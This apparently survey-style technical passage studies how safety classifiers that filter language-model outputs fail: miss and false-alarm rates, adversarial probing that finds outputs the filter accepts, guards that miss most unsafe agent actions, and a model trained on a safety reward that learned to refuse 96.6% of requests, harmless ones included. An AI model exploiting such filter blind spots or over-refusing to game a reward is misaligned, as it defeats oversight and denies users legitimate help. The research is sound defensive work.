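One test of consensus sampling used three sources of images, one of which hid a 67-bit number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of the prompts when it had one try and on none when it had four. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, because the unsafe source gave its own picture a probability of 1, and the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely.

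## Experiments that passed a model's outputs through a learned classifier

The formula for the harm left after filtering is only as reliable as the miss and false-alarm rates used in it. Two early experiments, from 2021 and 2022, filtered a language model's outputs with a trained classifier, resampled when the classifier rejected a text, and had people check the results. The models were small even at the time, so their absolute rates of harm are mostly of historical interest. The filters' errors are still useful to study because the researchers reported them in unusual detail.

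### A toxicity filter with four tries

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of making a model's output less toxic. The base model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. The filter was BERT, an older and smaller language model, trained on online comments to predict the share of annotators who would call a text toxic. A score of 0.01 means it predicted that about one annotator in a hundred would.

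The system drew up to four continuations of a prompt and showed the first one that scored below 0.01. If none did, it showed the one with the lowest score. This rule combines a threshold with best-of-n selection and never refuses, so a text with a very high score could still reach the user if the model wrote nothing better in four tries. The filter therefore only reweights high-scoring texts, whereas a threshold with unlimited tries would truncate them.

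Welbl and colleagues scored the outputs with Perspective API so that they weren't evaluating the filter with the same classifier that did the filtering. They generated 25 short continuations for each of 100,000 prompts, as well as 100,000 texts without a prompt. The table shows the probability that at least one of 25 texts is toxic and the average of the highest toxicity score among the 25.

| Prompts | Chance of a toxic text, unfiltered | Filtered | Highest score, unfiltered | Filtered |
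|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 1% | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Non-toxic | 44% | 5% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Toxic | 87% | 31% | 0.72 | 0.42 |

The chance of a toxic text in 25 draws levels off as it approaches 100%, so it understates improvements on prompts that start out very risky. If every prompt in a group carried the same risk, the chance that a single text is toxic would have fallen from 2.3% to 0.2% on non-toxic prompts, a factor of about eleven, and from 7.8% to 1.5% on toxic prompts, a factor of about five. These factors are rough because real prompts differ in risk, but the filter seems to have worked less well where the model was more toxic.

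One likely reason is the limit of four tries. If 90% of the continuations of a prompt score below 0.01, all four tries fail only one time in 10,000. If only 10% do, all four fail 66% of the time, and the user gets a text the classifier rejected. The classifier may also miss a larger share of the toxic texts that follow toxic prompts. These results can't be used to separate the two effects.

Filtering the outputs reduced toxicity more than filtering the training data. When Welbl and colleagues trained a new model on only the least toxic 22% of C4, the chance of a toxic text was 17% on non-toxic prompts and 41% on toxic ones. Adding the output filter to that model lowered these figures to 1% and 8%.

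### When most of the alarms are false

The automatic scores were now so low that it was unclear whether they still measured toxicity. Welbl and colleagues therefore had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations from each version of the system, including extra texts with high scores. Average human ratings fell along with the automatic scores, so the improvement was real. The raters noticed little or no loss of quality from the output filter, and found 98% of the texts comprehensible with or without it.

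After strong detoxification, the raters found that most continuations with a Perspective score above 0.75 were not toxic. This result covers several methods and combinations of them, including filtering the training data and steering the model's internal activations during generation, so it does not measure the effect of the output filter alone.

The judge's high scores can become less reliable after detoxification because fewer of the texts are toxic, even if the judge recognizes toxicity as well as before. Suppose a model writes 10,000 texts, of which 300 are toxic, and the judge gives high scores to 200 of the toxic texts and 50 of the harmless ones. Four in five high scores are then correct. If detoxification removes 95% of the toxic texts and none of the harmless ones, the judge gives high scores to 10 toxic texts and the same 50 harmless ones, so only one in six high scores is correct.

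The false alarms included a description of a beer, which scored 0.90, and an advertisement for bass lessons, which scored 0.95. Both came from a model that had filtered training data and an output filter. The beer description included the phrase "a hint of spiciness", and the advertisement mentioned a bowing technique called spiccato. Five of the seven high-scoring examples that Welbl and colleagues print from this model contain a word whose first four letters spell an ethnic slur, which may have raised the scores.

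The rank correlation between human ratings and Perspective scores was 0.49 for the unfiltered model, 0.35 with the output filter alone, and 0.17 when the training data was filtered as well. The filter removes the obvious cases, which leaves Perspective with the harder ones. Welbl and colleagues doubt that lowering the automatic scores further would make the outputs less toxic to people. The human ratings are also an imperfect standard, because agreement between raters was only fair, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

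### How a small change in loss can hide a missing topic

A filter that rejects too much could stop a model from writing about some subjects at all. Researchers often check for this damage by measuring the model's loss, the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens of some test documents. A low loss means the model is likely to produce text like the test documents. Welbl and colleagues proved that what an output filter removes has almost no effect on this measure.

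Their proof uses a filter that accepts every approved document and accepts the others with a tiny probability ε, so that the system can't get stuck in an endless loop. The acceptance function a(x,y) is then never below ε, and the acceptance rate Z(x) is never above 1. It follows that

q(y|x) = p(y|x) a(x,y) / Z(x) ≥ ε × p(y|x).

Taking −ln of both sides and dividing by n, the number of tokens in the document, shows that the filter adds at most

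−(1/n) ln ε

to the loss per token. The filter's decision affects the probability of a document once, but the loss spreads that effect over all of its tokens.

Suppose a biased classifier flags every text about actresses, and ε is one in a hundred million. Since −ln ε is 18.4, the loss on a 500-token article about an actress rises by at most 18.4/500, or 0.037 per token, which is about 1.5% of the base model's loss of 2.40. If one test document in ten is about an actress, the average loss rises by less than 0.004. Someone who looked only at the loss would conclude that the filter had almost no effect, even though the system would almost never write about an actress.

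The bound depends on ε being above zero, because a filter that truncates has ε = 0 and therefore infinite loss on any rejected document. Raising ε from zero to one in a hundred million makes the loss negligible and makes no practical difference to users.

Welbl and colleagues calculated upper limits on the added loss for Wikipedia sentences about two groups of actors and four ethnic groups in the United States. At thresholds between 0.05 and 0.2, the filter added no more than 0.05 per token for any group. At the main experiment's threshold of 0.01, with unlimited tries, it added between 0.21 and 0.30. If these sentences average 25 tokens, each rejected sentence adds 18.4/25, or 0.74 per token, so the filter must have rejected roughly 30% to 40% of them. Few of these sentences are likely to be toxic, since they come from an encyclopedia.

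### Identity and dialect

The same paper's main findings on identity and dialect come from models whose training data was filtered but whose outputs were not. Perspective API gave a score above 0.5 to 27.9% of a set of tweets in African-American English, compared with 15.4% of tweets in white-aligned English. Removing high-scoring documents from the training data therefore tends to remove more text by and about some groups than others. Training on the filtered data raised the loss for every group that Welbl and colleagues tested. The loss rose more for text about female actors than for text about male actors, and among the ethnic groups it rose most for text about Hispanic Americans. It also rose more for tweets in African-American English, which the ordinary model already predicted less well.

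Filtering the training data also changed which outputs were falsely flagged. The word "gay" appeared in 4% of the ordinary model's outputs that scored above 0.5, and in 30% of those from the model trained on the least toxic 22% of the data. One of the researchers read 50 outputs and judged about a third harmless, a third toxic and a third unclear.

An output filter with the same biases would reject more harmless text about these groups, but it would not make the base model worse at writing it. The direct evidence on output filtering is that the added loss differed between groups. At the threshold of 0.01, it was 0.30 for text about female actors and Hispanic Americans, 0.27 for male actors, 0.24 for African Americans, and 0.21 for Asian and European Americans. If the sentences about each group are equally long, the filter rejected about 40% more sentences about Hispanic Americans than about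 European Americans. Differences in length could account for part of the gap in added loss.

### An injury filter on story completions

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wanted to study systems that must not fail even once. They chose an artificial task in which a physical injury to a fictional character stood in for a catastrophe. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters was given three sentences of fan fiction and wrote the next one. The new sentence was not allowed to introduce an injury at least as bad as a cut or a bruise, or to reveal that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. Illness and death counted as injuries.

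Redwood's filter was a 304-million-parameter classifier trained on 166,210 human-labeled examples. The system drew sentences until one scored below the threshold, up to a limit of 100, and showed nothing if they all failed. The limit was 25 times that of Welbl and colleagues, and the fallback could not cause harm.

Ziegler and colleagues set the threshold as low as they could without making the stories much worse. People compared filtered and unfiltered sentences for the same prompt and chose the better one, with ties counting as half, so 50% meant equal quality. The researchers required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to stay above 48%, which allowed thresholds of about 0.002. In a final check on 5,000 prompts, people preferred the filtered sentence 49.3% of the time (±0.7 points), even though a prompt with no accepted sentence counted as a loss for the filter.

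At the strict threshold, the filter rejected 25.5% of harmless sentences. This mattered little because a story can continue in many ways, and another sentence is usually as good as the one the filter rejected. But if a question has only one correct answer and the filter wrongly rejects it, every answer the filter accepts is wrong. Ziegler and colleagues caution that their strict threshold might reduce quality on other tasks.

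To measure how often the classifier missed injurious sentences, the researchers collected 100,033 new examples and had two people label each one, with a third settling disagreements. The classifier missed two of the 2,447 injurious sentences, a miss rate of 0.08%. With so few misses, the true rate could be from about 0.01% to 0.3%. The labels add more uncertainty, because the two labelers disagreed on 391 examples.

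Neither miss was graphic. In one, a character says "I won't die forgotten", and the next sentence is "She sighed. 'Not like Alex.'" The other mentions a "past life", which implies that someone has died. The researchers called the first clearly injurious and the second only technically injurious. The filter therefore reweights injurious sentences rather than truncating them, but on ordinary prompts the remaining ones are rare and mild.

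### Estimating failures after resampling

In this test, the harm rate h is 2,447/100,033, or 2.4%, the miss rate m is 2/2,447, and the false-alarm rate f is 25.5%. With these values, the simple formula gives 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, or about one injurious sentence in 36,000 accepted ones.

This estimate treats the whole test set as if it came from one prompt, so it is too optimistic if the misses cluster on prompts with low acceptance rates. The test had only one sentence per prompt, so these prompts seldom appear among the accepted examples, but resampling would nearly always produce an accepted sentence for them eventually.

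Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this with weights. For each prompt with an accepted sentence, they generated 100 more sentences and used the share that passed as an estimate of the acceptance rate Z(x). They then gave the accepted sentence a weight of 1/Z(x). A prompt with an acceptance rate of 50% appears among the accepted examples half as often as it should, so its weight is 2. At an acceptance rate of 1%, the weight is 100. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the missed injuries divided by the total weight of all accepted sentences:

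failure rate = Σ(weights of missed injuries) / Σ(weights of all accepted sentences).

With the filter, the rate of injurious sentences was 3.0 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 33,000, with a 95% interval of 0 to 7.0 × 10⁻⁵. Without it, the rate was 2.4%, so the filter reduced the rate about 800-fold.

The two estimates are close partly by luck. The weights restore each prompt to its full share, so the denominator should be close to the number of prompts, 100,033. The two missed injuries must then have a combined weight of about 3, or 1.5 each. The average accepted sentence has a weight of about 1.4, so the misses fell on fairly typical prompts. One more miss on a prompt with a weight of 100 would have raised the estimate to about 0.1%, more than thirty times as high.

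The interval doesn't account for this possibility. Ziegler and colleagues calculated the interval with a bootstrap, which repeatedly samples prompts from the original test, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the estimate each time. The interval starts at zero because about one in seven of these samples contains neither missed injury and so gives an estimate of zero. But no bootstrap sample can contain a rare, heavily weighted miss that wasn't in the original test. The researchers warn that they probably failed to find some misses of this kind, and that the true failure rate could be substantially higher.

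### Why the filter rejected a quarter of sentences, or more than half

Ziegler and colleagues report that their classifiers rejected about 25% of random examples but 50–60% of the sentences drawn during resampling. The classifiers and the generator were the same in both cases, but resampling draws more often from prompts whose completions the filter usually rejects.

Rejecting 50–60% of draws means that the system made 2 to 2.5 draws per prompt on average. If every prompt had an acceptance rate of 75%, the average would be 1.3, so some prompts must have taken very many draws. For example, if 98% of prompts have an acceptance rate of 76.5% and the other 2% have a rate of 2%, the filter rejects 25% of sentences with one draw per prompt. With up to 100 tries, the difficult 2% of prompts account for about 40% of all draws, and the overall rejection rate rises to 54%.

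Some prompts were so difficult that the filter accepted no sentence for them in the final quality check. One ended with creatures baring their teeth at a group of soldiers, and another with "He died in my arms". Another was a harmless line in which a character thanks someone and says they are on their way. For the story filter, these prompts took up computing time and left a few outputs blank. In a chat service, where a false alarm can leave a user without an answer, a small set of difficult prompts could account for most of the complaints.

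### Harder to attack, but no safer in ordinary use

The test used ordinary prompts, so it didn't measure how well the filter works against someone trying to get an injury past it. To measure that, Ziegler and colleagues paid contractors to look for injurious sentences that the classifier accepted, then trained it further on such examples, a method called adversarial training. This roughly doubled the average time a contractor needed to find a new miss, from 13 to 26 minutes with special software and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. By one researcher's ratings, the new misses also tended to be less severe.

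Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary prompts. The four versions of the classifier missed two, three, two and two of the 2,447 injuries, and the weighted failure rates ranged from 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.9 × 10⁻⁵, with widely overlapping intervals. The test was too small to detect a moderate improvement. Even if adversarial training had halved the miss rate, there would still have been two or more misses about a quarter of the time in a test of this size.

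Harmful outputs that a filter makes very rare can still be easy to find for someone who looks for them. On ordinary prompts, about one accepted sentence in 33,000 was injurious, but a contractor with the right software could find an injurious one in less than half an hour. Most of the contractors' examples were mild or ambiguous, but in about an hour one researcher found an accepted sentence in which a character unambiguously dies.

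### Guard models in 2026

Redwood's miss rate of 0.08% is far lower than recent tests have found for guard models, which are trained to recognize many kinds of harm in chatbot prompts and answers. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on 5,000 answers from two ordinary models and from versions of them altered to stop refusing harmful requests. Three larger models voted on whether each answer was safe and labeled 45% unsafe. The guard with the best balance of errors, the larger version of YuFeng-XGuard, missed 10.6% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 14.8% of the safe ones.

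Tests that replace flagged answers with refusals also give a miss rate, which is the rate of harmful answers after filtering divided by the rate before. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026), which studies how web search affects the safety of language models, an output filter reduced the rate of harmful answers from 24.6% to 3.6% when the models did not search the web, a miss rate of about 15%. When the models worked as agents that retrieved web pages, the filter reduced the rate from 46.4% to 5.1%, a miss rate of 11%.

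The last column of the table below shows the odds of harm after resampling divided by the odds before, which equals m / (1 − f). The bottom row comes from *HazardAuditor* (2026), which tested guards on records of AI agents' steps.

| Test | Outputs | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Share of the odds that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Story sentences | 0.08% | 25.5% | 0.1% |
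| Wu and colleagues | Chatbot answers, YuFeng-XGuard | 10.6% | 14.8% | 12% |
| *Relevance as a Vulnerability* | Answers without web search | 15% | 7–9% | 16% |
| *Relevance as a Vulnerability* | Answers by agents with web search | 11% | 21–25% | 14% |
| *HazardAuditor* | Records of agents' steps, Qwen3Guard | 89% | 0% | 89% |

The recent guards leave a share of the original odds of harm over a hundred times larger than Redwood's filter did, but their task is much harder. Redwood's classifier had to recognize only one kind of harm in single sentences, and it was trained on outputs from the same generator it later filtered. Its threshold was also far stricter than a guard's usual setting. The 800-fold reduction is therefore evidence of what a narrow, specially trained filter can do on ordinary prompts. For a general guard on a chatbot, a five- to tenfold reduction fits these tests better, although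 their labels are less reliable than Redwood's because models, not people, made most of them.

In the test with web search, the system replaced flagged answers with refusals, and 5.1% of requests to the agents led to a harmful answer. If the system had instead resampled until an answer passed, the rate would have been about 11% according to the formula. The true rate would be higher if harmful answers clustered on particular prompts.

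### The same guard on different outputs

A guard's errors depend on which model wrote the text and on the type of text. Wu and colleagues found that ShieldGemma, a guard from Google, had an F1 score of 62 on answers from the Qwen family of models and 51 on answers from the Gemma family, while YuFeng-XGuard scored 87 and 85. YuFeng-XGuard did somewhat worse on the reasoning that models write before their answers than on the answers themselves, missing 13.7% of unsafe passages in the reasoning. Its F1 score was only 35 on answers to prompts in simple codes and ciphers.

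Qwen3Guard missed 4.2% of harmful answers in the synthetic test by Waibl and colleagues, but 89% of the unsafe records of agents' actions in one of the benchmarks in *HazardAuditor*. It raised no false alarms in either test, so a low false-alarm rate is very little evidence of a low miss rate. On another benchmark, ShieldGemma flagged only 1% of the unsafe records. Both guards were trained on prompts and chatbot answers, and an agent's harmful action may not look like harmful text. *HazardAuditor* also reports a guard trained for such records that was right 91.5% of the time on a third benchmark, so a classifier can learn to judge agents' actions.

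*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that guards reading only the prompt miss a larger share of the harmful requests that a model answers than of those it would have refused anyway.

### Whether a stricter threshold would help

Llama Guard 3 makes the opposite trade-off to Redwood's classifier. In *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), it flagged an average of 0.07% of a model's answers to ordinary, harmless questions. But Hu found that it missed 34.5% of harmful items in a benchmark that mixes prompts, statements and model outputs. If both rates applied to a model with a harm rate of 1%, the guard would reject 0.7% of answers, which users would hardly notice, and lower the harm rate to 0.35%.

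An operator could lower the guard's threshold and accept more false alarms, as Redwood did. How much this helps depends on the scores of the harmful answers the guard now misses. A small change will catch most of them if they score just below the threshold. But if they score near zero, as both of Redwood's misses did (below 0.002), the threshold may have to fall so far that the guard also rejects a large share of harmless answers.

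Some guards make many confident mistakes. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measures how often guards are wrong when their confidence is above 90%. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guards in its tests, but their confidence was less reliable than that of the paper's own guard, and Qwen3Guard made confident errors substantially more often. Hu found that four dedicated guards were better calibrated on average than general-purpose models, but their confidence still typically differed from their accuracy by about 13 percentage points, compared with about 20 for the general models. Hu also cites an earlier audit that tested nine guards on twelve benchmarks and found them overconfident.

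A stricter threshold may still work when a guard is poorly calibrated, since a threshold depends only on the order of the scores. To predict its effect, an operator needs the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at several thresholds, measured on outputs of the model that the guard will filter.

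## Training the model against its own filter

Rejection sampling assumes that the proposal stays the same while the sampler accepts and rejects draws. Language model developers often break this assumption on purpose by training the base model on the filter's decisions so that it writes fewer answers the filter would reject. This saves computation but changes the filter's error rates, because the miss rate depends on which harmful answers the model writes.

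### Filtering twice

Passing the accepted distribution q through the same yes-or-no filter again does not change it. Every answer that q can produce has a(x,y) = 1, so the second acceptance rate is 1.

Applying a soft rule a second time does change the output, because an answer that passes each check with probability a passes both with probability a². In the earlier example with three risk groups, a second pass would lower the harm from 0.93% to 0.77%. Repeating the rule endlessly would leave only the low-risk group, where 0.10% of answers are harmful.

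### Training on accepted outputs

Fine-tuning a model on selected outputs, which developers also call "rejection sampling", builds the first pass of the filter into the model. In the earlier example with a harm rate of 1%, a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the filter accepts 500 harmful answers out of every million the model writes, and 0.052% of accepted answers are harmful. A model that learned to reproduce the distribution of accepted answers exactly would have a harm rate of 0.052% without any filter.

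However, the filter would now accept everything the model writes, so its miss rate would be 100% even though the classifier had not changed. An operator who still assumed a miss rate of 5% would expect about 0.0026% harmful outputs after filtering, a twentieth of the true figure. The filter's logs would show no rejections, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of safety.

In practice, training removes only some of the harmful answers that the filter would catch. Suppose it removes 90% of them and none of those that the filter would miss. A million answers would then include 950 harmful ones that the filter catches and 500 that it misses. The model's harm rate falls from 1% to about 0.15%, but the filter's miss rate rises to 34%, and the same 500 harmful answers still reach users. Users benefit only if training also reduces the harm that the filter misses. It may well do so, because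 a model that learns to refuse a type of request also stops writing the harmful answers to it that the filter would have missed.

It can also be difficult to get enough accepted outputs to train on. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues that required the word "amazing", so few of the base model's texts passed that ordinary fine-tuning on them soon stopped yielding improvements. A method that drew new samples from the model as it learned did better, because more and more of its samples passed. Safety filters usually accept most answers, so this problem mainly affects dangerous prompts.

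### Many rounds of retraining

If a model can't copy the accepted distribution exactly, the filter rejects some of its outputs in every round, and repetition does matter. Suppose a model outputs numbers that follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a verifier accepts only numbers between −2 and 2. The verifier cuts off more of the upper tail than the lower, so the accepted numbers average 0.72. If the developer moves the center of the bell curve to 0.72 and keeps its width, the new model still produces some numbers above 2. The next round moves the center to 0.53, and later rounds bring it ever closer to 0, the middle of the verifier's range. If the correct center was 1, each round makes an initially correct model less accurate.

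*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for linear regression. If the number of accepted samples grows from round to round, the model's estimate converges to the value built into the verifier, even if that value is wrong. A stricter verifier changes only the speed of convergence. The first rounds can still improve the estimate, because filtering removes random error before the verifier's bias builds up.

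Their experiments with an image generator fit this account. The generator started with 500 pictures of handwritten digits and retrained for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. It improved quickly and then leveled off when the verifier had been trained on 60,000 real pictures, but plateaued early or got worse with weaker verifiers. None of these tests involved harmful text. For a safety classifier, the comparable bias would be consistently scoring one type of harm as safe.

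### A second check with different errors

To reduce the missed harm further, a developer needs another check that catches some of it. Suppose a second classifier also has a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, and the system accepts an answer only if both classifiers do. The table uses the same million answers.

| Errors of the two classifiers | Harmful answers accepted | Harm after filtering |
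|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25 | 0.0026% |
| Correlation of 0.56 | 291 | 0.030% |
| Identical | 500 | 0.052% |

The second classifier reduces the remaining harm twentyfold if its errors are independent of the first's, but removes nothing more if their errors are identical. The middle row uses the average correlation that Hossain and colleagues found between leading models on a different task. At that correlation, the second classifier removes only about two in five of the remaining harmful answers. Training the model on outputs that pass both classifiers would build this lower rate of harm into it, but the harm that both miss would remain.

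### Rewarding a model for passing

Developers can also use the filter's verdict as a reward in reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn high rewards. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes such an experiment on Qwen3-4B, a small chat model. The reward was 1 if the filter labeled both the model's reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The researchers used two other models as judges to avoid measuring success with the filter they had trained against.

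Both judges rated at least 99.7% of the trained model's answers safe, but the model achieved this by refusing 96.6% of requests. The test had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the model must have refused at least 130 of the harmless ones.

A second version of the reward added a score for helpfulness and penalized refusals. The refusal rate fell to 5.3%, but the two judges now gave different estimates of how much training had reduced harm. WildGuard, another guard model, rated 1.9% of answers unsafe, down from 35.3% before training, a roughly nineteenfold reduction. The larger language model Qwen3-235B rated 13.5% unsafe, down from 52.5%, a roughly fourfold reduction. Qwen3-235B may simply be stricter, or the two guard models may both miss kinds of harmful answers that the trained model learned to produce.

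The choice of training prompts may also have protected some of the guard's misses from training. The researchers drew eight answers to each prompt and dropped the prompt if the guard gave all eight the same label, because such prompts teach the model little. This removed any prompt where all eight answers were harmful and the guard missed them all.

### Boundary Guidance

Ball and Haupt's *Don't Walk the Line* (2026) argues that training a model to avoid rejection pushes its answers towards the classifier's threshold. An answer that barely passes gets the same reward as one that passes easily, so training doesn't push answers further from the threshold. Classifiers make most of their mistakes near the threshold, so both misses and false alarms would increase.

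Training a model against its own filter could plausibly make its answers gather near the filter's threshold, but this doesn't follow from the reward alone. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the base model. With this penalty and a yes-or-no reward, ideal training multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, whatever its score. Answers would gather near the threshold only if training in practice departed from this ideal, for instance if the model learned the smallest change that gets a harmful answer accepted.

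Ball and Haupt's theorem concerns the value of the model and filter as one system. Let t be the classifier's score, with higher scores for less safe answers. Showing an answer with score t has value U₀(t), which never rises as t rises, and rejecting it has value U₁(t), which never falls. The threshold τ is the score at which these two values are equal. Below τ the system shows the answer, which has value at least U₀(τ), and above τ it rejects the answer, which has value at least U₁(τ). The system's value is therefore lowest at the threshold.

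The theorem allows the value to stay flat on one side. Suppose showing a harmless answer is worth 1, showing a harmful one −1, and refusing 0, and let t be the true probability of harm. The value is then 0.8 at t = 0.1 but 0 at both t = 0.5 and t = 0.9, so a clearly harmful answer is worth no more than a borderline one.

Boundary Guidance nevertheless rewards both directions equally. Its reward is

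u + |t − 0.5|,

where u is a helpfulness score from a reward model and t is the probability of "unsafe" from Llama Guard 2, an older safety classifier from Meta. Scores of 0.1 and 0.9 both earn a bonus of 0.4. Ball and Haupt trained four models this way on 7,880 prompts, about half of them jailbreaks. Training did move the scores outwards. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers to jailbreak prompts with scores below 0.1 or above 0.9 rose from 87% to 97%.

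GPT-4.1 then rated the harm in each complete system's output from 0 to 3. Rejected answers counted as 0, so the scores reflect harm that got past the filter. The table gives the averages, including those for models trained on only one part of the reward.

| Model | Untrained | Helpfulness only | Distance from threshold only | Boundary Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
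| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Boundary Guidance reduced harm in all four models, and helpfulness stayed about the same or improved. For the three Qwen models, however, training on helpfulness alone worked about as well, so only Gemma clearly benefited from the added term. The smallest model scored 0.01, but it had learned to refuse almost everything.

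Ball and Haupt did not compare their method with a model trained to avoid rejection, so their results show that it improves on untrained models but don't test the claim that ordinary training against a filter pushes answers towards the threshold. Each result also comes from a single training run.

The measured effect on helpfulness also depends on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash, like GPT-4.1, rated all four models trained only on distance from the threshold as less harmful than before training. But it rated three of them as less helpful, whereas GPT-4.1 rated only the smallest as less helpful.

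### When harmful answers become easier to catch

In one variant, the reward encouraged answers with high unsafe scores when a classifier judged the prompt unsafe, on the theory that the filter would catch clearly harmful answers more easily. The filter rejected many more answers, 305 instead of 33 for Qwen2.5-14B, but the average harm that got through rose from 0.14 to 0.27 for that model. It also rose for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma.

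If a model writes nine times as many harmful answers, the filter's miss rate must fall to a ninth of its previous value for the number that reach users to stay the same. A filter that truncated harmful outputs would have blocked all the extra harmful answers, but this one only reweighted them.

The standard version of Boundary Guidance has a related weakness, because a harmful answer with a score of 0.01 gets the same 0.49 bonus as a harmless answer with that score. Both injuries that Redwood's filter missed had scores this low. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that their method could increase harms that a classifier confidently misclassifies.

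### Searching for rare bad outputs

Reinforcement learning is also limited when harm is rare, because it directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model produces one during training, and this happens less often as the model improves. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called RePULSe to address this. In the paper's smaller experiment, an ordinary training run sampled 400,000 answers. If one answer in a million is bad, a run of that size would produce fewer than one bad answer on average.

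RePULSe trains a second language model to find bad answers. Its target is the distribution

σ(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) × e^(−βr(x,y)),

where p is the model under training and r is the score from a reward model. This is roughly a safety filter in reverse, since it favors low-reward answers that the model is still fairly likely to give. With β = 5, lowering an answer's reward by one point multiplies its weight by about 148. The researchers also tried a hard version that keeps only answers below a reward threshold. It worked less well, partly because it gives the second model nothing to learn from when no sampled answer falls below the threshold.

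Each training step works as follows:

1. The second model, called the learned proposal, writes several answers to a prompt.
2. The program weights each answer by its target probability divided by the probability that the learned proposal gave it. This corrects for differences between the learned proposal and σ.
3. The learned proposal trains on the weighted answers to match σ more closely. Its training objective penalizes it for leaving out any kind of bad answer that σ contains.
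4. The main model writes its own answers, and trains to minimize

−(average reward of its own answers) + α × (average of log p(y|x) over the weighted answers).

The first part of the loss is ordinary reinforcement learning, and the second lowers the probability of the bad answers that the learned proposal found. Setting α to zero removes the second part. Values of α between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked best, because higher values reduced the average reward too much.

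One experiment was small enough to measure the probability of a bad answer exactly. DistilGPT2 completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and an answer counted as bad if it contained a token from a short list, mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning quickly made bad answers less likely but then improved little. RePULSe kept lowering their probability and made them far less likely than the other methods did, with nearly the same average reward. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, typical answers became "member member" and "contributor contributor", which scored well on the toxicity classifier but would be no good to a reader.

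The larger experiments used models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters and a mixture of harmful and ordinary prompts. They included the penalty, which forces some trade-off between average performance and rare bad answers. Zhao and colleagues found that RePULSe improved this trade-off, most clearly where bad answers were already rare. RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model, since the learned proposal used the rest of the computation. It also appeared to reduce the success of an automated attack that adds an optimized string to the prompt, although this test had only ten prompts.

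RePULSe may be less useful when the main model could still improve a lot through ordinary training. With weaker penalties, where training takes longer to converge, RePULSe did worse than ordinary methods that made twice as many updates. The learned proposal may also have too few examples to learn from if the main model rarely gives bad answers to begin with. At a larger scale, the learned proposal would be dangerous if it leaked, because it is trained to write harmful text.

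The larger experiments counted an answer as bad if the reward model used in training scored it below a cutoff. If that model scored a harmful answer highly, the second part of the loss would not make the answer less likely, and the results would not count it as bad. The same limit applies if a developer uses RePULSe with an output filter's score as the reward, because harm that the filter misses would receive a high reward. A reward model with different errors could reduce some of that harm, as an independent second classifier could.

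## Measuring the rare harmful outputs that remain

Most safety tests take one answer, or a handful, for each prompt. That is enough to catch a model that often gives harmful answers, but not one that gives them once in 10,000 tries. To measure how much such tests miss, Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT safety benchmark, without any jailbreak wording or output filter. They recorded each model's greedy answer, which uses the most probable token at every step, and then sampled 10,000 answers at a temperature of 1.

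| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples also affects which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but to more with over 1,000 samples per request.

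With this many samples, the judge's mistakes could affect the results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a completely harmless model would still appear to fail on 63% of requests. The Olmo result suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, because a false-alarm rate above about one in 50,000 would by itself have produced a failure rate above Olmo's 17.9%. False alarms could explain Llama's 74% only if the judge makes many more of them on Llama's answers than on Olmo's. Some of the flagged answers are only mildly harmful. One, to a request about fake passports, warned that making them is illegal before it listed general steps.

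### Importance sampling

Measuring a rate of one in a million by plain sampling takes millions of answers per prompt. Importance sampling needs far fewer. The evaluator draws answers from a different model g that gives harmful answers often, then corrects for the difference by weighting each answer. With k samples, the estimate of the query risk is

r ≈ (1/k) × Σ harm(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ|x) / g(yᵢ|x),

where harm(y) is 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unsafe model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, and each of these answers is a thousand times less likely under the base model. In 500 samples there are about 50 harmful answers, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. Plain sampling would probably have found no harmful answer at all in 500 tries.

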